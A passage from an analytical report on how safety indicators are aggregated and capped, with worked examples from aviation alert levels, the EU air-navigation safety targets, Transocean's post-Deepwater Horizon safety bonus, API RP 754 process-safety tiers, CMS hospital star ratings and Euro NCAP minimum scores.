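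A more serious weakness is that an organisation with a bad record gets generous limits. If its rates were ten times those in ICAO's example, at 35, 25, 35 and 25, its lines would be at 35, 40 and 45. It could record 34 every year without an alert, while the organisation in ICAO's example would have one at 4.6. The NRC rejected thresholds based on the mean and standard deviation of all plants for a related reason, but here an organisation's own failures are enough to raise its limits.

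The alert lines also move when performance gets worse. If the first organisation's next four readings are 5, 4, 5 and 4, the first 5 causes an alert. But when the organisation recalculates the lines from those readings, the highest line rises from 4.5 to 6, and a reading of 5 no longer causes an alert under any of the rules. Conversely, if an organisation improves and its readings become low and steady, its lines move close to its average, and a trivial increase can set off an alert.

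Alert levels therefore help detect change, but they don't show whether an organisation was safe to begin with. That requires a limit that doesn't depend on the organisation's past performance. Regulators can set one alongside the alert levels. For example, the Tanzania Civil Aviation Authority's *Safety Performance Indicators* (2025) has separate columns for alert levels and target levels. A target solves the problem only if it is a fixed standard. If it were a small improvement on last year's result, the worst performers would still have the easiest targets.

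### A minimum level for each objective

The European Union's performance scheme grades air traffic control providers on five safety management objectives, each from A to D, with D the best. EUROCONTROL's *EoSM*, a short description of the measure, explains that the grades come from verified answers to a questionnaire.

The scheme sets a minimum for each objective. The table compares two hypothetical providers with the levels required by the end of 2029. In the averages, A counts as 1 and D as 4.

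| Objective | Required | Provider 1 | Provider 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety culture | C | C | D |
| Safety policy and objectives | C | C | D |
| Safety risk management | D | D | B |
| Safety assurance | C | C | D |
| Safety promotion | C | C | D |
| **Average** | **3.2** | **3.2** | **3.6** |

If the scheme required an average of 3.2, both providers would pass and the second would rank higher. Under the actual rule the second fails, because its excellent safety culture cannot make up for weak risk management.

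Within each objective, a provider's weakest answer also determines its level. In the 2020–2024 questionnaire, which had three questions on risk management, a provider with two answers at D and one at C was at level C for that objective.

The Performance Review Body, which advises the European Commission on the scheme, reported in its *Advice on the Union-wide target ranges for RP4* (2023) that 16 of 36 providers met all the 2020–2024 targets in 2022, two years before the deadline. Its *PRB Annual Monitoring Report (AMR)* for 2022 shows that 18 providers met the target for risk management, seven more than planned, and 27 met the targets for the other four objectives, three fewer than planned.

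The minimum doesn't show how far the other 20 providers were from their targets. Eleven needed to improve only one or two answers, while eight had to improve all three answers on risk management. The review body publishes the number of deficient answers for each provider, which provides some of this detail. It expected every provider to meet the targets by the end of 2024, but thought two or three were at risk of falling short on a few questions.

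A minimum can also be too easy to meet. In 2015, the first year of the 2015–2019 period, 30 of 31 providers met the target for safety culture, and the review body concluded that the target had not been challenging enough. By the end of the period, 28 had met all their targets. The other three, in Cyprus, Latvia and Sweden, were each one level short on at least one objective.

### The rules for 2025–2029

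The European Commission adopted the current targets in June 2024. They are D for risk management and C for the other four objectives, as in the previous period, but the review body expected a revised questionnaire to make these levels harder to reach. The planned revision would add topics such as fatigue and cybersecurity and lower some answers from D to C. The review body assumed that most providers would start the new period one level lower than they had finished the last. A fall from D to C between 2024 and 2025 might therefore reflect only the change in the questionnaire.

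The review body also expected the questionnaire to cover how safety interacts with the scheme's other goals, but proposed no minimum level for this. The omission is significant because the scheme also sets targets for delays, costs and direct routes, and the review body warned that efforts to reduce delays and shorten routes could put pressure on safety margins.

National plans must match or exceed the EU's safety levels, according to *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1040* (2025). In practice, this requirement applies to the final year. The European Commission accepted a Croatian plan that keeps safety culture at B until 2028 and raises it to C in 2029. Hungary's provider plans to reach the required level for risk management in 2028.

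The Czech provider plans to reach it only in 2029 and to stay at B for safety assurance in 2025. In *Commission Decision (EU) 2025/1053* (2025), the European Commission accepts these levels but objects to the plan's maximum penalty for excessive delays, which it asks the country to raise from 0.75% of the provider's costs to at least 1%. The decision mentions no financial penalty for missing a safety level.

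The minimum levels are therefore targets, and a provider below them can continue to control traffic while it improves, although it must still comply with ordinary safety regulations. A reasonable argument against tying money to the safety levels is that providers answer the questionnaire themselves and would have more reason to exaggerate.

### When better reporting looks like worse safety

Any indicator that counts incidents can rise because staff report more of them. Suppose an organisation has five incidents per 10,000 flights and staff report 60% of them, giving a recorded rate of 3. If a campaign raises reporting to 95%, the recorded rate rises to 4.75 with no change in safety. In ICAO's example, that would be above the highest alert line.

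When the organisation recalculates its alert levels, they adjust to the new reporting rate, but they would also adjust to a real deterioration in safety. Until the recalculation, managers have to explain an alert that they caused by rightly encouraging reports, and some may find it easier to discourage reporting.

The first Composite Risk Index divides by the number of reports so that changes in reporting do not distort it. In 2017, reports of operational incidents rose by 65% and all reports by about 38%, yet the index fell. Pejovic takes this as evidence that the method works. But dividing by reports also makes the index insensitive to a real increase in incidents. If the true number of incidents of every kind had risen by 38%, the average per report would have stayed the same.

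Pejovic also found that countries with more reports tended to have lower normalised scores, and suggested that a good reporting culture might explain this. That is possible, but the formula would produce some of the same pattern anyway, because it divides by both reports and flight hours, and busy countries tend to have more of both.

The revised index measures reporting directly, using the number of reports a country files, the number per flight hour, and the ratio of severe incidents to milder ones. The ratio can help to identify missing reports. If two countries have similar traffic and ten severe incidents each, but one reports 90 mild incidents and the other 990, the first probably leaves many unreported. It could also have fewer mild incidents, and the ratio alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

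The EU's minimum levels avoid the problem because they do not depend on the number of incidents. The revised questionnaire was also meant to ask more about "just culture", the principle that staff should not be punished for honest mistakes, which makes them more willing to report them. The drawback of the minimum levels is that a provider could earn a D on every objective while its aircraft came too close together more often each year.

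Reporting the rate of severe incidents per flight hour separately would help to fill that gap. Staff can overlook a minor deviation, but a near-collision that two crews and a controller have seen is harder to leave unreported. Severe incidents are rare, so the rate will vary by chance from year to year, but a reporting campaign should affect it much less than it affects the total.

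## Oil and gas: injury rates, executive bonuses and process safety

Oil companies commonly judge safety by the total recordable incident rate, or injury rate for short. It is the number of work-related deaths, injuries and illnesses needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked, about what a hundred full-time employees work in a year. A death and a cut that needs stitches each add one to the count. Injury rates at BP's US refineries had been falling before an explosion at one of them killed 15 people in 2005. In 2010, an explosion on the drilling contractor Transocean's rig Deepwater Horizon killed 11 people. Transocean still reported its lowest injury rate on record for that year and paid its executives a safety bonus.

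### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit when they overfilled a processing tower. Relief valves opened, and flammable liquid shot out of a stack that had no flare to burn it off. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the explosions and fires killed 15 people, injured 180 and cost more than $1.5 billion.

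Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the liquid in the tower was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. The operator's screen displayed the product leaving the unit but not the liquid going in. Investigators also found that the float inside a high-level alarm was corroded and had a hole in it. Faults like these injure nobody until the tower overflows, so an injury rate could not reveal them.

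Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, said that BP executives in London had received audits and studies of the refinery's problems but did too little about them. In 2004 the executives challenged their refineries to cut budgets by another 25%, according to EHS Today's *CSB*. Merritt also said that BP's board either did not get information about process safety (the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions) or failed to respond to it, according to Claims Journal (2007). BP often assessed risks at its refineries, but concentrated on personal safety hazards such as slips, falls and vehicle accidents.

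At the Chemical Safety Board's urging, BP set up and paid for an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, examined all five of BP's US refineries. It accepted that BP had significantly improved personal safety, but its report, quoted by Izundu, said the company had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that process safety was acceptable. This conclusion is about how BP managed its refineries in general, because the panel was not asked to find the root causes of the explosion.

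The government also relied on injury rates. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces US workplace safety law, conducted only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, although the refinery had fatal accidents between 1985 and 2005. A Chemical Safety Board investigator explained that OSHA concentrated on sites with high injury rates, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. If a refinery prevented falls, OSHA could therefore be less likely to inspect its towers and valves.

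The argument that reducing minor injuries should also reduce disasters is reasonable for falls but much less convincing for explosions. Safety managers have long used it to defend injury rates, picturing accidents as a pyramid with many minor injuries at the bottom and a few disasters at the top. It assumes that the same carelessness causes both. A worker who trips on a stair could have tripped on a high platform, but explosions depend on things like gauges, relief systems and corrosion.

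Suppose a refinery's employees work 4 million hours in a year and have 14 recordable injuries, a rate of 0.7 per 200,000 hours. The next year, better footwear and handrails prevent seven injuries and halve the rate. Meanwhile, neglected maintenance raises the yearly chance of an explosion from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50. There is still a 98% chance of no explosion that year, in which case the managers see only the lower injury rate.

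### How Transocean calculated its 2010 bonus

Deepwater Horizon exploded on 20 April 2010 while drilling BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people, nine of whom worked for Transocean. In its proxy statement the following April, Transocean (2011) told shareholders how it had calculated executives' bonuses for 2010. Each executive had a target bonus, which was 100% of salary for the chief executive, and could earn between nothing and twice the target. The table combines the proxy statement with details the company disclosed later. The last column shows how many percentage points of the target bonus each component contributed.

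| Component | Weight | Target | Result | Payout | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury rate | 12.5% | 0.73 | 0.74 | 95.2%, cut to 0 | 0 |
| Potential severity rate | 12.5% | 38.0 | 35.35 | 134.8% | 16.9 |
| Cash flow measure | 50% | $1.05 billion | $226 million | 0 | 0 |
| Net spending on new rigs | 10% | $685 million or less | $792.6 million | 0 | 0 |
| New business software | 15% | Launch, training and reliability goals | Top of all three scales | 187% | 28.0 |
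| **Total** | **100%** | | | | **44.8** |

The company reports a total of 44.8%, but the 173% payout it gives for software would make the total only 42.8%. Calculating the software payout from the company's scales for launch date, training and reliability gives 28 points, which brings the total to 44.8%. Executives therefore earned more for installing software than for safety, and nothing for the company's finances.

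The disaster barely changed Transocean's injury rate. The company's employees worked about 40.4 million hours in 2010, so a rate of 0.74 means about 150 recordable incidents. The nine deaths were included in that count and raised the rate by less than 0.05. Nine sprained ankles that needed medical treatment would have raised it by the same amount.

Transocean had devised the potential severity rate to deal with this weakness. Managers gave each incident a value for how badly it could have hurt someone, from 1 for first aid to 30 for a death. The company then added up the values, multiplied by 200,000 and divided by hours worked. In a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, Transocean (2011) gave the figures for Deepwater Horizon:

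- Deepwater Horizon: 383 × 200,000 / 113,032 = 677.7
- whole fleet: 7,133 × 200,000 / 40,357,446 = 35.35

The rig's rate was 19 times the fleet's, but the rig accounted for only 0.3% of the hours worked. The roughly 130 other rigs diluted its result, just as extra indicators dilute a failure in an average. Without Deepwater Horizon, the fleet's rate would have been 33.5. If another rig had added the same 383 points, the rate would have been about 37.2, which was still better than the target. This half of the safety component would therefore have paid about 110% after two such disasters in one year.

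The scale also stops at 30, however many people an incident could kill. Thirteen dropped tools that could each have killed someone, but hit nobody, would together score 390, more than Deepwater Horizon scored for the year. The measure has no points for spilled oil. It leaves out incidents involving contractors' employees, so it excluded two of the 11 deaths.

Altogether, the disaster lowered the formula bonus by only about six percentage points of the target. That estimate comes from removing the nine deaths from the injury rate and the rig from the severity rate, then reapplying the company's payout scales.

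### The "best year" and the override

In the proxy statement, Transocean acknowledged the "tragic loss of life" but said that by these two measures it had recorded "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". SEC staff asked for the basis of the claim, and the company supplied its past results. The last column of the table below shows what its directors decided about executives' bonuses.

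| Year | Injury rate | Potential severity rate | Employee deaths | Bonus decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.90 | 32.79 | 0 | No override reported |
| 2008 | 0.86 | 34.01 | 2 | Cancelled the safety part |
| 2009 | 0.77 | 41.49 | 4 | Cancelled the whole bonus |
| 2010 | 0.74 | 35.35 | 9 | Cancelled half of the safety part |

The injury rate improved every year while deaths rose from zero to nine. No year since 2000 had more deaths, and only 2001 had as many. Transocean adopted a stricter method for the severity rate in 2009, so the better rates reported for 2007 and 2008 are not directly comparable with the 2010 rate. Under the stricter method, the 2008 rate would have been about 43.5. The company gave no adjusted figure for 2007, but a proportional increase would make it about 42. The claim was therefore probably true of the injury and severity rates even though deaths had risen,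 which is a good reason not to treat the two rates as a summary of safety.

Under the bonus plan, a fatality "may override the safety performance measure", but the directors on the compensation committee decided whether it did. For 2010 the chief executive, Steven Newman, recommended cancelling the payout for the injury rate, and the committee agreed. That cut his safety award from $239,232 to $139,378. But the committee kept the other half of the safety component, the severity rate, which paid more than the injury rate would have and more than its target amount. The table shows what other rules would have paid.

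| Rule | Share of target bonus |
|---|---|
| Formula with no override | 56.8% |
| Committee's decision for 2010 | 44.8% |
| Fatality gate on the safety part, as in 2008 | 28.0% |
| Fatality gate on the whole bonus, as in 2009 | 0% |

Transocean explained the harsher decision for 2009 by pointing out that deaths had occurred in four operating regions within a short time. Four separate accidents are better evidence of a company-wide problem than a single accident, even one that kills more people. This might justify a gentler penalty in 2010 than in 2009, but it doesn't explain why the 2010 penalty was also gentler than the one in 2008, when two employees died.

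The proxy statement caused an outcry. *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses* (Dittrick, 2011) quotes Interior Secretary Ken Salazar as saying that 2010 was probably the "greatest year of pain" for deepwater oil and gas. *Transocean's safety-bonus buffoonery* (Barr, 2011) puts the five top executives' bonuses at $898,282. Within days of the filing, the five said they would donate their safety bonuses, more than $250,000 in total, to a fund for the victims' families. Newman apologised and said the company had never meant to diminish the tragedy. The executives' decision had nearly the same effect as the 2008 gate, since they gave up the safety money and kept the rest.

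SEC staff kept asking why the committee had paid safety bonuses for 2010 after cancelling them in the two previous years. They also wanted investors to see how Deepwater Horizon's severity rate compared with those of the other rigs. Transocean's *Form 10-K/A* (2011), an amended annual report filed that November, dropped the "best year" claim and said only that the company had lowered its two rates. It added the number of deaths for three years and gave the range of individual rigs' severity rates, from zero to 677.7, without saying which rig had the highest.

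### Counting leaks separately

After Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board called for new indicators of process safety. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the US industry's trade association, responded in 2010 with Recommended Practice 754, a voluntary standard for refineries and petrochemical plants. The standard arranges its indicators in four tiers, from serious releases down to everyday management, and doesn't combine them into a score.

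| Tier | What companies count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with greater consequences | 500 kg of flammable gas escapes outdoors within an hour |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | 50 kg of the same gas escapes outdoors within an hour |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | A tower exceeds its safe operating limit, or a relief valve has to open |
| 4 | Operating discipline and management | Inspections of critical equipment are overdue |

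The amount that puts a release in Tier 1 or Tier 2 depends on how dangerous the material is, and is far smaller for a highly toxic gas than for a less hazardous material. A release of any size can also count as Tier 1 because of its effects, for example if escaping steam kills a worker or injures one who then misses work. A fall from a ladder with no release involved does not count in either tier, so a reduction in falls can no longer hide a rise in leaks.

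The four tiers run from the most lagging indicators (Tier 1) to the most leading (Tier 4), and Tiers 2 and 3 are partly both. A 60 kg gas leak, for example, is a past failure that may also be a sign of a larger leak to come. Companies report Tiers 1 and 2 in a standard form that allows comparison between companies. They choose Tier 3 and 4 indicators to suit each site, mainly for the site's own use.

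This division is sensible, but it means outsiders see only the rarest events. If a refinery averages one Tier 1 event every two years, it has a 61% chance of a year without any. If its risk doubles, the chance is still 37%, so one clean year is weak evidence that the refinery is getting safer. Tier 3 gives managers much more data. If safety system activations at a site rise from 50 to 100 a year, the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance.

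The Chemical Safety Board collected data on 19 startups of the unit at Texas City and documented earlier upsets in the same tower. Under the later standard, the refinery could have counted every startup in which the liquid or pressure went above its limit as a Tier 3 event. But the count would have depended on a working gauge, because it would miss a tower that held 158 feet of liquid while its instruments showed 7.9 feet.

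Like the injury rate, a simple count of Tier 1 events does not weight events by severity. A 500 kg leak that disperses harmlessly and an explosion that kills 15 people each add one to the count, so companies still need to report the worst events individually.

The Chemical Safety Board now lists the tracking of safety indicators among the industry's significant advances since 2005, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion*. The list also includes rules on worker fatigue and trailer placement, so it is hard to tell how much of any improvement came from the indicators.

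### Do fatality gates work?

The appeal of a gate on bonuses is that executives cannot profit from a safety record that includes a death. The two main objections are that it encourages people to hide accidents and that it punishes executives for bad luck.

Hiding accidents is a greater concern with injury rates than with deaths, because whether a cut needed first aid or medical treatment can be a matter of judgement. Transocean would have met its target with three fewer recordable injuries out of about 150. Beyond the target, each injury left out of the count would have added about $3,800 to the bonus of an executive with a target bonus of $900,000. That is a modest sum, but managers further down may also have bonuses or promotions that depend on the count. Nothing in Transocean's filings suggests that anyone manipulated the count.

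The severity rate creates a worse incentive because it relies on honest reports of what could have happened. A rig manager who honestly gives a near miss 30 points makes the company's safety record look worse, much as a reporting campaign does in air traffic control. Transocean had a process for reviewing managers' ratings, but reviewers could not correct the rating of an incident that nobody reported.

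Deaths are very hard to hide, but a company can still argue that a death was not work-related, or count only its own employees, as Transocean did. If a gate excludes contractor deaths, executives can protect their bonuses by giving contractors the most dangerous work. The solution is to count everyone who dies on the company's sites or while doing its work.

The objection about luck is stronger. Whether a falling pipe kills someone or lands a metre away may be pure chance, and large companies face that risk more often. Suppose fatal accidents are independent and two companies are equally careful. If the larger one averages two a year and the smaller one averages 0.1, the larger company will have at least one fatal accident, and so fail the gate, in 86% of years, compared with about 10% for the smaller.

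Transocean had at least one employee death in ten of the eleven years from 2000 to 2010. A strict gate that cancelled the whole bonus in any year with a death would have left executives with one bonus in eleven years. They would probably have stopped expecting a bonus and asked for higher salaries. Once one death had occurred in a given year, the gate would also have given them little reason to prevent a second.

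Defenders can reply that bonuses already depend on luck. An oil company's cash flow rises and falls with the price of oil, and executives who meet their targets because of the price rarely return the money. A low injury rate is partly luck too. It seems fair for people who gain from good luck to also lose from bad luck, particularly when workers bear the worst of it.

This reply justifies some penalty, but not necessarily the loss of the entire bonus. A fixed deduction for each fatal accident would preserve an incentive after the first one, and the company could adjust the deduction for its own size. If each accident cost 10% of the target bonus, four accidents would cost 40%. But a disaster that killed nine people would cost only 10%, so the plan would also need a rule for accidents with several deaths, such as cancelling the whole bonus.

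Transocean's experience shows the danger of making the whole override discretionary, because the largest number of deaths led to the smallest penalty in three years. Directors could still reasonably want discretion for cases that no rule anticipated. A better arrangement would make the deduction automatic but let directors reduce it if they publish their reasons, as the NRC does when it departs from its Action Matrix.

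Even a well-designed gate takes effect only after someone has died. Paying executives to reduce overdue inspections or safety system activations would reward them for acting earlier, but it would also give staff a reason to record inspections as done when they weren't, or to leave activations unrecorded. Tier 1 and 2 releases are probably a better basis for pay, because half a tonne of escaping gas is harder to overlook than a late inspection. Counts of overdue inspections and activations are more useful to the people running the plant if nobody's bonus depends on them.

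## Star ratings for hospitals and cars

Transocean's directors decided after each bad year how much the deaths should count. The US Medicare agency and Euro NCAP, a car-testing programme backed by European governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, write their rules in advance and apply them to everyone. Both reduce dozens of results to at most five stars, for patients and car buyers who may look at nothing else. Both also limit the stars after one bad result. The Medicare agency decides what counts as bad by comparing hospitals with each other, while Euro NCAP compares each car with a fixed standard.

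### How a US hospital gets its stars

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the US government's health insurance for older people. It has given hospitals an overall star rating since 2016. The calculation now has nine steps, which CMS's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings* (2026), a webinar for hospitals, explains:

1. CMS selects measures that hospitals already report publicly, leaving out any that too few hospitals report. It used 52 for the 2026 ratings.
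2. It puts the measures on a common scale.
3. It sorts them into five groups: mortality, safety of care, readmission, patient experience, and timely and effective care.
4. It averages each hospital's measures within each group.
5. It combines the group scores into a weighted average, the summary score. Timely and effective care has a weight of 12%, and the other four groups have 22% each.
6. It drops hospitals with too little data. A hospital needs at least three measures in at least three groups, one of which must be mortality or safety.
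7. It divides the rest into three peer groups, according to whether they have three, four or five groups with at least three measures.
8. Within each peer group, an algorithm sorts the summary scores into five clusters, which become one to five stars.
9. CMS limits the stars of hospitals with poor safety scores.

The common scale in step 2 is the z-score, which is the hospital's result minus the national average, divided by the standard deviation. CMS reverses the sign where a lower number is better. If the average infection rate is 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.4, a hospital with a rate of 1.8 is two standard deviations worse than average and scores −2. CMS standardises the group scores in the same way, according to the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). A score of zero therefore means average for that year.

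Step 8 uses k-means clustering. The algorithm starts with five centres, assigns each hospital to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average score of its hospitals, and repeats until no hospital changes cluster. The boundary between two clusters ends up halfway between their centres. If the four-star centre is at 0.3 and the five-star centre is at 0.9, the boundary is 0.6. If the best hospitals improve the following year and the five-star centre rises to 1.1, the boundary moves to 0.7, and a hospital that scored 0.65 in both years drops from five stars to four.

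Averaging measures within groups first, then giving each group a fixed weight, prevents measures added to one group from diluting another. In 2026, CMS added five measures of patient experience, which brought that group to 15, while safety has eight. Safety kept its 22% weight. If CMS had averaged all 52 measures together, the additions would have diluted safety, as extra questions dilute a failure in ICAO's audits.

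### Five stars with poor safety

A weight of 22% still leaves plenty of room for good scores in other groups to offset a poor safety score. The hypothetical hospital below has a safety score one standard deviation worse than average. If group scores follow a normal distribution, this puts it well inside the worst quarter of hospitals, which score below about −0.67.

| Measure group | Weight | Group score | Contribution |
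|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 22% | 1.0 | 0.220 |
| Safety of care | 22% | −1.0 | −0.220 |
| Readmission | 22% | 1.2 | 0.264 |
| Patient experience | 22% | 1.3 | 0.286 |
| Timely and effective care | 12% | 0.5 | 0.060 |
| **Summary score** | **100%** | | **0.610** |

A second hospital that scored 0.5 in every group would have a summary score of 0.5 and rank below the first. In general, a hospital whose safety score falls by one point can make up for it by raising its other four scores by 0.28 each.

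A hospital could get five stars with a safety score in the lowest quarter, but this was rare. When CMS analysed its July 2024 ratings, it found 14 such hospitals out of 2,847. Hospitals in the lowest quarter for safety usually did badly overall too, according to HFMA's *Medicare Program* (2025), a summary of the 2026 payment rule by an association of hospital finance managers.

Missing data can also change what the 22% represents. Six of the eight safety measures are rates of infections that patients catch in hospital, and the other two cover complications and similar harm. If a hospital reports all eight, each counts for 2.75% of its summary score. If a hospital is too small to report more than one, that measure counts for the full 22%, although it reflects little of the hospital's overall safety. If a hospital has no safety measures, CMS spreads the 22% over the other groups, which raises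 the weight of mortality, for example, to 28.2%. Such a hospital can still get a rating if it has enough measures in mortality and two other groups.

### A cap in 2026 and a deduction from 2027

In the November 2025 rule on Medicare payments for outpatient care, CMS changed the ratings in two stages. For 2026, a hospital in the lowest quarter for safety can't have more than four stars. From 2027, every hospital in that quarter loses one star, unless it has only one. Both changes apply only to hospitals with at least three safety measures. CMS (2025) presented them as part of a wider effort to raise patient safety.

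The table shows how the two rules treat hospitals in the lowest quarter, alongside a stricter cap that some people suggested when CMS asked for comments.

| Stars from clustering | 2026 cap | 2027 deduction | Suggested two-star cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In CMS's simulations with the 2024 data, the cap lowered the rating of the same 14 hospitals (0.5%), while the deduction lowered the rating of 459 (16%). The deduction affected less than a quarter of hospitals because one-star hospitals cannot be rated any lower and hospitals with fewer than three safety measures are exempt.

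The deduction also keeps more of the information from the other groups. Under the cap, a hospital that would have had five stars ends up level with one that earned four, while the deduction leaves them with four and three. However, two hospitals that would otherwise both have four stars could end up a whole star apart because their safety scores fall just on either side of the quartile line. Safety also counts twice, since a low score reduces the summary score and then removes a star.

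The 2026 results were close to the simulation. According to CMS's slides for the webinar, the agency rated 3,203 hospitals, gave 385 of them five stars and capped 15 at four. TechTarget reported that the ratings CMS then published reflected the new rule. Without the cap, about 400 hospitals would presumably have had five stars, so the cap lowered the rating of roughly one in 27 of them.

Ordinary movement in the ratings was much larger than the effect of the cap. Of the 291 hospitals with five stars in 2025, 105 had fewer in 2026, and the cap can explain at most 15 of those. Among all hospitals rated in both years, only 53% kept the same number of stars. Some of the movement comes from real changes in care, and some from new measures, changes of peer group and shifting boundaries between clusters. A hospital that loses a star for poor safety therefore looks like many others that lost one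 for different reasons.

CMS does not disclose which hospitals it capped, either to the public or in the hospitals' own confidential reports. A hospital can find out by checking whether its summary score falls in the five-star range for its peer group. Outsiders can use the software and data that CMS publishes to check any hospital the same way, but a patient choosing where to have an operation is unlikely to run statistical code. A flag next to the stars would cost almost nothing and would show patients which four-star hospitals CMS had capped.

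### Who escapes the cap

The requirement of three safety measures protects hospitals from losing a star because of one unreliable figure. It also exempts the 844 hospitals, or 26% of the 3,203 rated in 2026, that had fewer than three. Nearly all the hospitals in the middle peer group are exempt, since they are usually placed there because they lack safety data. Only 48 of the 749 in that group had enough measures.

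One hundred hospitals in the two smaller peer groups have five stars, but at most 82 hospitals in those groups have enough safety measures for the cap to apply. So at least 18 of the five-star hospitals, and probably far more, could not have lost their fifth star however bad their one or two safety results were.

A more basic limitation is that the cap itself depends on an average. Suppose a hospital's rate of one serious infection is three standard deviations worse than the national average, while its other seven safety measures are each half a standard deviation better. Its average is (7 × 0.5 − 3) / 8 = 0.06, which is slightly better than the average hospital, so it keeps all its stars. CMS has stopped the other four groups from fully making up for poor safety, but it still lets good results on one kind of harm offset bad results on another. The NRC's Action Matrix would not allow this,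 because a single Red counts no matter how many Greens there are.

### Objections and answers

Many of the people and organisations that commented on the proposal supported it. HFMA summarises the objections, which came from both directions.

Several commenters thought the change would overvalue safety relative to other things that matter to patients. CMS answered that a hospital in the lowest quarter for safety can still get four stars if it does well on other measures. That is true under both rules, but it's a better defence of the cap than of the deduction, which also takes a star from hospitals that had only two or three. It is also an odd reassurance for patients, because a hospital among the worst in the country for infections can have a rating that most people would consider good.

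Others wanted CMS to go further and either limit hospitals in the lowest quarter to two stars or bar them from getting four or five. CMS replied that the other groups still provide important information about quality. As the table above shows, the two-star cap would have been gentler than the deduction on hospitals that earned two stars, but much harsher on the best ones.

A few commenters worried about small and rural hospitals, which have fewer resources to spend on improvement. CMS said its simulation did not show a strong link between the type of hospital and its safety performance. The exemption for hospitals with little data also eases this concern. In the middle peer group, 39% of hospitals are "critical access" hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, compared with less than 0.5% in the largest peer group. However, the exemption also means that patients in rural areas benefit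 less from the new rule.

Another complaint was that patients would find the changes confusing. CMS promised to consider plain-language explanations. These are surely needed, but explaining the method won't help patients who can't see which hospitals it affected.

The most technical objection is to the use of a quartile. In its webinar, CMS acknowledged that a hospital could lose a star even though its overall performance had improved, if other hospitals improved their safety faster. The agency defended the choice by saying that all hospitals should be working to reduce harm, and that a quartile puts pressure on more than a few extremely bad performers. It added that it retires measures once most hospitals do very well on them, and that none of the safety measures is close to that point. These arguments are reasonable for now, but they would weaken if infections became rare everywhere, because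 CMS would then be taking stars away over differences too small to matter to a patient.

### England: limits without a ranking

Inspectors from the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care in England, ask whether a service is safe, effective, caring, responsive and well-led. They rate the service on each question as outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. The CQC does not rank services against each other.

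Under its long-standing guidance for combining the five ratings, a service would normally be good overall only if no question was rated inadequate and no more than one was rated "requires improvement". One inadequate rating therefore normally limited the overall rating to "requires improvement", even if the other four were outstanding, and two normally made it inadequate. The word "normally" left inspectors some discretion.

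In late 2023 the CQC began introducing a new framework with a second limit one level down. Inspectors scored several "quality statements" under each question from 1 to 4, and the CQC converted each question's total into a percentage. A result of 63% to 87% was good, but if any statement scored 1, a question in that range could be rated no higher than "requires improvement". Safety has eight statements. If seven scored 3 and one scored 1, the total would be 22 out of 32, or 69%, which is in the good range, but the limit would lower the rating to "requires improvement". One very bad score within safety is therefore enough to change its rating, a protection that the US safety group lacks.

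Penny Dash's 2024 review of the CQC for the government criticised how the framework calculated ratings, including its mixing of new results with some from inspections years earlier. In October 2025 the CQC proposed to stop scoring quality statements and have inspectors rate each of the five questions directly. That would also remove the arithmetic limit, so inspectors would have to judge how much one very bad result should count. The ratings might be easier to understand, but two inspectors could treat the same failure differently.

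### A minimum in every area for cars

Euro NCAP crashes new cars, tests their automatic braking and other aids, and gives each model up to five stars. Since January 2026 it has grouped the results into four stages: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety. A car needs a minimum percentage of the points in every stage to reach a given number of stars, so its weakest stage determines its rating.

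Euro NCAP applied the same principle to different areas before 2026. The table shows the minimum percentages for cars tested from 2020 to 2022 and the results of the Dacia Jogger, a cheap seven-seat family car that Euro NCAP rated in 2021.

| Area | 5 stars | 4 stars | 3 stars | 2 stars | 1 star | Jogger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult occupants | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 70 |
| Child occupants | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 69 |
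| Pedestrians and cyclists | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 41 |
| Safety assistance | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 39 |

The Jogger reached the four-star level for adults and the three-star level for children, pedestrians and cyclists. Its score for safety assistance, which covers features such as speed warnings, lane-keeping and seat-belt reminders, was one percentage point below the two-star level. It therefore got one star overall, though it would have had three if safety assistance had not been counted.

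The closely related Dacia Sandero Stepway scored the same 70% for adults and 42% for safety assistance, and got two stars. The Jogger lost points because it had no seat-belt reminder for its third row of seats.

The usual complaint about the rule is that a buyer could wrongly take one star to mean that the Jogger collapses in a crash. Dacia's customers want cheap cars, and its managers have said they would rather accept fewer stars than add expensive equipment that customers don't want. Euro NCAP can reply that preventing a crash is better than surviving one, and that an average would let manufacturers trade one for the other. Neither the Jogger's plain average of 55% nor the minimum shows where the car is weak, but Euro NCAP prints the four percentages next to the stars, so a buyer can find the reason there. CMS publishes nothing comparable about its cap.

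### When one reading cancels a whole test

Besides the minimum percentages for each area, Euro NCAP has a second override within individual crash tests, for dummy readings that suggest a high risk of serious injury. Most readings are scored on a sliding scale, with full points up to one value, none beyond a higher one, and a proportional share in between. Some also have a "capping limit". If a reading exceeds it, the car loses all its points for that test, including those for unharmed parts of the body.

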